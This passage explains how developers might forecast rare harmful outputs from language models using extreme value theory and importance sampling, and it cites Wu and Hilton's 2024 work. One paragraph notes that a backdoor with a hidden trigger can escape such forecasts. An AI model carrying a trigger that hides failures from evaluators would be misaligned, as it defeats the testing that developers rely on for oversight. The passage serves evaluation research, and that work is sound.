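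Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests how to extend the pattern. A simple version assumes that the share of queries with an elicitation probability above $u$ is proportional to a power of $\ln(1/u)$. Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the largest elicitation probability is $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000, and the tenth largest is $e^{-20}$. Halving $\ln(1/u)$ then makes such queries ten times rarer. The forecast for the worst query follows by repeated halving:

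| Queries | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0045% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% |

The fitted curve implies an overall failure rate of about four in a million, so sampling one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have only a 0.4% chance of showing a failure.

The forecast depends heavily on the few most extreme queries. If the largest of the 1,000 probabilities had been $e^{-12}$, the same calculation would give 7% for the worst of a million queries, and if it had been $e^{-8}$, the result would be 60%. The largest value easily varies this much by chance. Fitting the curve to more of the high values makes the forecast steadier, but including queries too far from the extreme can give the wrong slope.

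The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the tail keeps its shape. A hidden trigger can violate the second assumption, because queries without the trigger may give no sign of how the model behaves when it is present. A reassuring forecast is therefore evidence about failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next, but it provides little evidence about backdoors.

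In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) study a related problem, which is how to estimate the probability of an output that is too rare for random sampling, given a formally specified distribution of inputs. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output and corrects for the search with importance weights. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's logits, the scores it uses to pick the next word, and estimates the output's probability from the tail of that distribution. On small language models, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were better than random sampling.

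Importance weighting can reduce the number of queries needed when the evaluator deliberately chooses a test distribution with more failures than deployment has. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million, and all the failures lie in a region that makes up one request in 100,000. It then fails on 10% of requests in that region. With 900 queries drawn from the region, the evaluator can estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Randomly sampling deployment requests would take about 100 million queries to reach the same precision.

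If the model also fails outside the region, this estimate is too low, and a developer can't tell that from the 900 results. To weight the results correctly, the developer also has to know how likely each input is in deployment. Wu and Hilton can calculate this because they specify the distribution themselves, but a developer can only guess what requests people will send after release.
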